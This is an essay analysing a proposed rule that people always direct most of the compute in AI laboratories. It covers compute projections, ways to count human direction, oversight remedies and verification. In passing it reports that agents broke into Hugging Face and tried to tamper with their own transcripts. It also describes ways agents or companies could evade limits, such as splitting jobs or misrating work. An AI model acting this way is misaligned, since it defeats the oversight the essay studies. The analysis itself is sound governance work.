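A share also says nothing about the amount. If the world's compute tripled every year, AI systems limited to 49% of it would direct 4.4 times all of today's compute in two years' time. The latest measured growth is slightly lower. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the calculation is:

0.49 × 2.6² ≈ 3.3

AI would direct more compute than exists today after about nine months, and 3.3 times as much after two years. One published estimate is that better methods make training three times as efficient every year. At that rate, AI could use its share after two years to train systems that would take about 30 times today's total compute to train with today's methods.

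The capacity to run agents may be growing even faster. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 4.6 times in the same year, because running agents depends on memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. If that growth continued for two years, 49% of the resulting capacity would be more than ten times today's total. An inspector who counted only arithmetic operations would miss much of this increase.

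Growth in compute could slow. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. But a 49% share in two years would be smaller than today's total only if total compute grew by less than 43% a year.

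A leading company's compute may grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. After two more years of growth at that rate, 49% of OpenAI's compute would be 7.8 times its total compute at the start of those two years.

According to the same estimates, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them. A worldwide majority rule might therefore not have restricted any of them then, but it might later. In a simple projection from Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples would have about 80% within five years.

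An absolute limit on AI-directed compute would stay the same as a laboratory's compute grew. Suppose the invented laboratory with 60,000 research chips increases its research compute 2.6 times a year. After two years it has the equivalent of about 406,000 of the original chips. AI could direct nearly 203,000 of them under the majority rule, but only 30,000, or about 7%, under a limit fixed at that number. Like any absolute cap, the limit would need revising as software improved.

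Whether to limit AI's share of compute or the total amount it directs depends on the danger. If the worry is that AI will come to outweigh people, limiting its share makes sense, because the compute that people direct then grows along with the compute that AI directs. If the worry is instead that AI could design a weapon or a much better successor, the amount matters more, since giving people more chips elsewhere makes neither task harder. A rule could use both limits and apply whichever was lower. AI would then never direct most of the compute, and the amount it directed could grow only when an authority decided that this was safe.

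### Could a minority be enough?

A company would not need half its compute to automate research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute would support 20 million AI researchers, so 1% of it would support 200,000, or 20,000 at the low end of their estimate.

Agents would also need compute for experiments, but 49% might well be enough for a runaway loop. In the growth model, whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research and the elasticity of substitution, and the number of chips affects only the speed. With λ at 1.2, ten doublings of software efficiency took 35 months on all the laboratory's chips. If AI has only 49% of the chips and people's research on the rest contributes nothing, progress still accelerates, but the first doubling takes 14 months instead of six, and all ten take nearly seven years. The slower start is temporary if the laboratory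 keeps buying chips, because if its stock grows 2.6 times a year, AI's 49% is as large as the whole original stock after nine months.

But if the elasticity is below 1, a software-only loop would probably run down even with every chip the laboratory has. So there is no reason to think that a loop becomes self-sustaining when it gets half the compute. The majority rule could give people more time and would leave them with compute of their own, but neither prevents a runaway loop by itself.

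Serious harm could take far less compute. About 1,200 agents took part in the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. If each used as much compute as one of the 20 million AI researchers, together they used about 0.006% of OpenAI's inference compute. Even if each used a hundred times as much, the total was only 0.6%, so a limit anywhere near half would have made no difference.

Supporters of the rule can answer that people would have the other half for monitoring and defence. With more than half of the chips, people could use a model as large as the agents' own to read everything the agents produced at least once, since reading a token takes about as many operations as generating it. If agents had most of the chips and used them mainly to generate text, people would not have enough compute to check all of it this way.

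The reply is fairly strong for defence against hacking. Chan and colleagues think that in largely digital fields, attacks and defences could both move at the speed of AI, so more compute on the defenders' side should help. The reply is much weaker for biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves. People have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time, and having 51% of the chips doesn't replace that work.

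The reply also assumes that people use their majority of compute for defence. In the invented laboratory, 40,000 of the 70,000 chips that people direct serve customers. A company could promise to switch those chips to defence in an emergency. But if the defence had to respond within seconds, AI would need to run it without waiting for specific human decisions, and the chips it used might then count towards AI's share.

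### Why regulators look at chips

Compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a set of data, but a chip can be in only one place at a time. A government can stop a company from buying chips. A cloud provider can cut off a customer that breaks the rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator could therefore reach most of it through those five companies.

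Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. It can draw about 1.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI tracks the construction of such sites using satellite images and building permits. Someone who lost access to a large site could not quickly build another, since projects of this size usually take several years and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two (Epoch AI).

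Regulators can count compute in standard units, such as H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a worldwide total, published in January 2026, that covered chips from only five suppliers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The total is estimated from financial reports and analysts' figures because exact sales numbers are often secret, but a government could order the five companies to report them.

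These are good reasons to regulate the amount of compute, but weaker reasons to regulate the shares directed by people and by AI agents, because a satellite cannot show whether a person or an agent chose the experiment running inside a data centre.

The most serious objection to governing compute is that a given ability needs less of it every year. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. If a frontier model can help somebody plan an attack today, a downloadable one may be able to do the same within months, on hardware too small for any regulator to notice.

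Limits on compute are a poor way to control abilities that already exist. They are more useful against a race to build better models, because laboratories need compute for experiments and large training runs. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains from new methods appear only at scale, someone with a small cluster would also benefit much less from each method than a frontier company would.

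A thousand smuggled H100s could run many agents, but they would provide only about 0.14% of the computing power at New Carlisle. To match that site, smugglers would need hundreds of thousands of chips and enough electricity for a large city. They could spread the chips over many buildings, which would work well for agents that run separately but badly for a frontier training run, in which the chips have to exchange data constantly. Customs records would probably miss smuggled chips, so official figures could understate how much compute a country has.

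Rival countries are harder to deal with, because they can build large sites openly and refuse inspections. For now, most of the compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 there and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

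If only the United States adopted the majority rule and AI directed 49% of American compute, that would be about 35% of the world's total, or three and a half times all the compute in China. The rule would also allow the American amount to keep growing. If the United States instead froze AI-directed compute at that amount, China could match it in about 16 months, assuming China's total compute grew by a factor of 2.6 each year and AI could direct all of it. A share is therefore easier for one country to adopt alone, although an absolute limit is safer if every major country accepts it.

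## Can human direction be defined and checked?

Nobody can enforce a majority without a rule for counting which compute people direct, and the choice of rule can determine whether a laboratory has that majority. A second invented laboratory has 100 units of compute, each of 1,000 chips. Customers use 50 units, experiments use 30, the training run for the next model uses 10 and internal agents use 10. Agents chose the experiments that run on 18 of the 30 experiment units. Customers let agents work unsupervised on 20 of their 50 units. AI chose the design of the next model, but a person approved the training run.

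| What counts as AI-directed | AI's units | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal agents | 10 | 10% | 20% |
| Also the experiments that agents chose | 28 | 28% | 56% |
| Also customers' unsupervised agents | 48 | 48% | 56% |
| Also the training run that AI designed | 58 | 58% | 76% |

The first and last rows describe the same laboratory, but people direct 90% of its compute under one rule and 42% under the other. If the rule covers only research, people lose their majority once the agents' experiments count.

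Even the first row is open to dispute. If a researcher told an internal agent to fix a particular bug, one could fairly call the agent's chips human-directed, because a person chose the job. But if setting a goal always makes compute human-directed, AI directs none of the 100 units.

There is a strong case for counting the experiments that agents launch, because an agent running on a few chips can start a job that uses a thousand. Customers' agents are a harder case, because the company often can't tell whether a customer is watching an agent, and finding out could mean reading the customer's private work. But if the company leaves all customers out of its count, another AI developer could rent its agents to do research that appears in nobody's total.

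The training run is awkward because one judgement decides how all ten of its units are counted. The laboratory could instead divide the units between people and AI. If AI made a fraction *x* of the design choices, it would direct 48 + 10*x* units, and people would lose their majority once *x* reached one fifth. However, I know of no sensible way to establish that AI made a fifth of a design, because one choice about training data may matter more than fifty small settings.

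A rule also needs to specify the period over which people's share of compute is measured. An annual average would let AI direct every chip for almost half the year, provided people directed every chip for the rest. Since the proposal says "always", measuring the share daily would fit it better.

The laboratory could also get back under the limit without reducing the amount of compute that AI directs. Suppose AI directs 58 of its 100 units, and the laboratory rents 17 more and tells its staff to fill them with pointless jobs. AI's share falls to 58/117, or 49.6%. To prevent this, somebody would have to judge whether the human-directed jobs were worth running.

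### From shares of work to shares of compute

Anthropic already publishes a measure of how much of its research AI does, which it introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind the measure, which Epoch AI developed. At level 0, AI plays no part in the work. At level 3, it collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads". At level 5, it would find a problem, then devise, build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

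Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic drew these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings.

Turning the index into a majority rule would first require choosing the level at which AI counts as directing the work. AI already directs more than 90% of the work if the threshold is level 3, and none if it is level 5. A threshold of level 4 gives 26%, but the difference between levels 3 and 4 is roughly the difference between close direction and supervision, which is what people disagree about.

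The index also measures work, and a share of work can be very different from a share of compute. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks and AI leads 26 of them. If each of those tasks uses five times as much compute as each of the others, AI leads 64% of the compute:

(26 × 5) ÷ (26 × 5 + 74) ≈ 0.64

If each uses a fifth as much, AI leads about 7%. A compute rule would therefore have to rate jobs and weight them by chip-hours.

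The index can also stay the same while the size of the tasks changes. "Fix the export button" and "Build a better model" could both count as high-level prompts. If Claude led 26% of the work this year in tasks that took an hour, and 26% next year in tasks that took a month, people would have given up a great deal of direction, but the index would not have changed.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Small errors matter near a threshold. If AI directs 55% of a laboratory's compute, but the rating model mistakes a tenth of that for human-directed compute, the laboratory reports that AI directs 49.5% and passes. The rating model may also be a copy of the model the rule restricts, which is a good reason for someone else to do the rating.

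Anthropic may be closer to a usable figure than the index indicates. It calculated that safety work received about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July, and about 12% of the compute for "AI-driven" research. To calculate the second figure, it must have had some way to separate AI-driven research from the rest. That category's size and definition would be close to what is needed to apply the research version of the majority rule. However, one week is a small sample, and a company could choose a flattering one.

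### Working time, tokens and interventions

Anthropic's index at least produces a percentage. OpenAI's label "research intern" describes only what a system can do, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives several other figures that someone might use to calculate a share, but they support different conclusions.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents did about 76% of the work as measured by working time. OpenAI also sorted the tokens its coding agents produced into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning still accounted for a minimal fraction of the tokens, which makes it seem that people do nearly all of the directing.

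But directing a lot of compute takes very few tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens, enough to choose a training run and explain why. The training run in the first section took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 30 billion times as many. So an agent could choose every experiment in a laboratory even if planning were a tiny share of its output. The figure is reasonable evidence of how researchers use agents, but almost no evidence of who directs the compute.

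OpenAI also counted interventions and found that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one from a person. But whether somebody stepped in is a poor test of whether a person directed the task. A task would pass if a researcher wrote a vague instruction and later fixed a file name, but fail if the researcher wrote a precise instruction and never had to correct the agent. Laboratories with error-prone agents would also appear to have the most human direction, because their agents need the most correction.

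### Levels that describe the person's role

The Chinese paper about "the last AI built by humans", which appeared on 10 September 2026, describes five levels of self-improvement. According to Live Science, people lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, AI identifies its own weaknesses and decides how to address them, and eventually it improves the way it improves itself. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which attributes the scale to Duan and colleagues, places its own system for robots at the first three levels at once.

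These levels classify systems, but a compute rule has to classify jobs. A level 5 AI could rewrite its own method of improvement on only ten chips, within a budget and a test that people had set, while a level 1 AI could use fifty thousand chips to carry out a person's instructions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also distinguishes a system's autonomy from the strength of the evidence that it improves itself, so a high level would not by itself prove that a self-improvement loop was running.

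A scale in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) would be easier to adapt, because it sets out what people do at each level. At level 2, people control the research programme and intervene repeatedly. At level 3, people fix the question and the range of experiments, and the system chooses and runs experiments within those limits. At the more autonomous end, people set only high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and points for review.

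A sensible rule would draw the line just above level 3, counting compute as human-directed if a person had fixed the question, the permitted experiments and the budget before the job began. That would include the automated searches of 2017 and an agent's assigned comparison of 200 versions of a training method, but not a job whose only instruction was "Build a better model." In the invented laboratory, suppose people had fixed all three for 8 of the 18 units of experiments that agents chose. AI would then direct the other 10 units and the 10 used by internal agents, for a total of 20 of the 50 research units, or 40%, compared with 56% under the earlier rule.

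Companies would have an incentive to set very wide ranges of experiments. "Any change to the training code" is a range, but it leaves nearly every choice to the agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who describes self-improvement with limited human direction has to specify how much people are involved and where. A rule would need the same detail. For instance, it could require the person setting the range to name the measure of success and the parts of the system that the agent may change.

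### Nominal direction

Human direction is nominal when a person gives an instruction or approval but determines very little of what the compute does. This can happen because the instruction is too broad or because the person can't assess what they are approving.

Anthropic describes how its employees progress from fixing a specified fault, to investigating why a network slows down, to deciding what the team should build next. The person who hands over the task goes from deciding almost everything that matters about it to deciding almost nothing, though the instruction may be one sentence long in either case.

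The number of hours an agent works is a poor guide to whether people are directing it. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, agents worked for a combined 800 hours on a problem that people had chosen, with a score that people had defined. That seems to me a fairly good example of human direction, but it would not be if the agents had spent those hours following the instruction "Build a better model."

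Jobs of this size are becoming common. The top 10% of OpenAI's researchers by token use each use more than $7,000 of tokens a day at customer prices, so one of them could match the experiment's $18,000 of compute in under three days.

People could not approve every step that Anthropic's agents take. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August, and it analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Spending ten seconds on each decision would take 2.8 million hours, which is a month of full-time work for about 17,000 people.

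Software does this checking instead. A monitor examines every action before the agent takes it and blocks about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, or one or two in every thousand. About 50 of those reach a person, which is roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts. These figures don't measure how often people direct the work, because the monitors look for dangerous behaviour and the researchers who started the agents presumably read the results too.

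OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen at the sessions several teams held to help researchers troubleshoot experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Coding agents now answer many of the questions researchers used to bring. This may simply be more convenient, but it could also mean that fewer people will eventually understand the infrastructure well enough to tell whether an agent's fix is good.

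### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to limit run length. A laboratory could require a person to renew any agent's job after 1,000 chip-hours. But an agent could split its work into 200 jobs of 1,000 chip-hours each and use 200,000 without needing a renewal. The limit would have to cover everything that follows from one instruction, including the jobs of any agents that the first agent starts. This looks feasible, since OpenAI's counts of simultaneous agents already include subagents started, directly or indirectly, by the agents a researcher launched. Even with such a limit, a researcher could renew the work every morning without reviewing it.

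A laboratory could also require a certain number of human decisions per unit of compute. The invented laboratory's experiments run on 30,000 chips, which provide 720,000 chip-hours a day. One decision per 1,000 chip-hours comes to 720 decisions a day. If a careful decision takes half an hour, 45 researchers working eight-hour days could make them all, which a large laboratory could afford. One decision per 10 chip-hours would take 4,500 researchers.

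A fixed ratio works badly for large jobs. The training run in the first section used about 4.2 million chip-hours, so the looser ratio would require 4,200 decisions about a run that involves perhaps a few dozen important ones, and staff would invent the rest. A better rule would require decisions where they most affect the outcome. According to OpenAI, its people still choose the research goals, pick the ideas and findings that deserve more work, and make the decisions about scaling up, pausing and deployment. A regulator could require the same, with a named person responsible for each decision.

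Requiring human decisions would slow research down as agents got faster. Anthropic described its code-review bottleneck as a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Human decisions would be a deliberate bottleneck of the same kind, and managers would feel constant pressure to get through them faster. If one person approved all 720 decisions in a four-hour afternoon, the timestamps would show an average of 20 seconds on each.

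Timestamps would not expose a reviewer who waited half an hour and then clicked "approve". Evaluators could test for that by planting flawed proposals among the real ones. If one in twenty proposals were flawed, the 720 daily decisions would include 36 flawed ones. A reviewer who approved 30 of those 36 would not be assessing the work. Evaluators would also have to check how often the reviewer rejected sound proposals, because someone who rejected half of all proposals at random would catch about half of the planted ones.

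This test is the best of these remedies because it measures whether people understand what they approve. But someone must understand a flaw to plant it. If agents began to propose research that no person could follow, reviewers could pass every test and still approve that research without understanding it.

### What outsiders could check

Most methods of monitoring compute detect that a job ran, and only a few can help to establish who chose it.

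| Evidence | What it can establish | Can it show who chose the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much compute a company has | No |
| Power use | Roughly how busy the chips are | No |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like training or inference | No |
| Compute accounting | How much compute each model used | No |
| Job logs | What ran, when, and from which account | Only who launched it |
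| Prompts and transcripts | What a person asked for and what the agent added | Often, if the record is complete |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether people understood what they approved | Yes, for the jobs they examine |

Chip counts are still necessary, because nobody can calculate a share without a reliable total. Power use gives a rough check that a company isn't hiding a busy site, but it can miss large changes in how the company uses its chips. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, Astra-class models' chip use in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%, while other models' use rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the loss, so electricity meters would probably have shown little change.

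Workload classification tries to distinguish training from inference using signs such as how much data the chips exchange, since a large training run needs far more communication between chips than serving customers does. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it involves generating attempts at tasks, which looks like ordinary inference. Even a perfect classifier could not show whether a person or an agent designed a run, because it would classify two identical runs the same way.

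In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre proposes a common technical standard for counting the operations used to train and run a model, so that developers can report comparable totals. A cap on total compute needs such a standard. A rule that people direct most compute would also need a record of who directed each job, and the standard would have to define "directed".

Job logs come closer to showing who directed the compute. A company's cluster can record which account launched each job, but agents may use a researcher's account, and then work an agent chose is logged under a person's name. Laboratories could fix this by giving agents their own accounts and linking each job to the instruction it came from. They would also need to keep the log where agents can't alter it, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

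Even a perfect log of who launched each job can be misleading about who directed it. A researcher might ask an agent which experiment to run, copy its answer and launch the job personally. Another might specify every detail and have an agent launch the job. The log would list the first job under a person and the second under an agent, although the agent chose the first experiment and the researcher designed the second. An evaluator would have to compare what the researcher asked for with what ran. Asking staff afterwards is a weak substitute. One of METR's criticisms of Anthropic's staff survey in May was about how finely the questions divided the subject, and "Did you choose this experiment?" would have the same problem.

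### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as its automation index. It promises them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* compares the access to that of the company's own employees. The difference could matter because an ordinary employee may not be able to read another team's prompts.

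With that access, evaluators could pick chip-hours at random and look up the job behind each one instead of reading everything. Jobs that used more compute would be more likely to be picked. With about 2,400 picks, evaluators could estimate AI's share to within two percentage points, 19 times out of 20. At 20 minutes a job, this would take five people about a month, or less if many picks landed on the same large job. Disagreement about what to count would be a bigger problem than sampling error. If two evaluators classified a tenth of the compute differently, their estimates could differ by up to ten points.

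METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests how such an arrangement might work. Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish says this work was separate from the embedded evaluators but illustrates why they are a good idea, because reviewers with more access form a clearer picture.

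Secrecy should interfere less with checking a majority rule than it did with that assessment. METR had to explain why research was speeding up, and Anthropic feared that the explanation would help its rivals. An evaluator could report that people directed 54% of research compute, as measured by a published counting rule, while revealing almost nothing about the research. This would require giving the evaluator a guaranteed right to publish that number and the company no say in who does the counting.

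### Agreements between rivals

Agreement on embedded evaluators is much harder to reach between countries than within one. To find out who chose an experiment, inspectors from a rival state would have to read prompts and research plans, which are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets. Chip counts and power readings are far less intrusive, but they don't show who chose an experiment. Governments that don't trust each other could therefore verify a cap on total compute much more easily than a rule that people direct most of it.

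One way around this would be to separate the chips physically. A laboratory could put 51% of its compute in a cluster that agents can't reach, where a person has to launch every job with a hardware key. Inspectors would then check the size of the two clusters, the connections between them and whether the keys work, without reading any prompts. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra suggest that a laboratory can confine one kind of work to a dedicated environment fairly quickly.

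The laboratory could no longer lend idle chips in the human cluster to its agents. The people with the keys could still launch whatever the agents in the other cluster recommended. They would have to launch each job by hand, which would limit the number of jobs but not their size.
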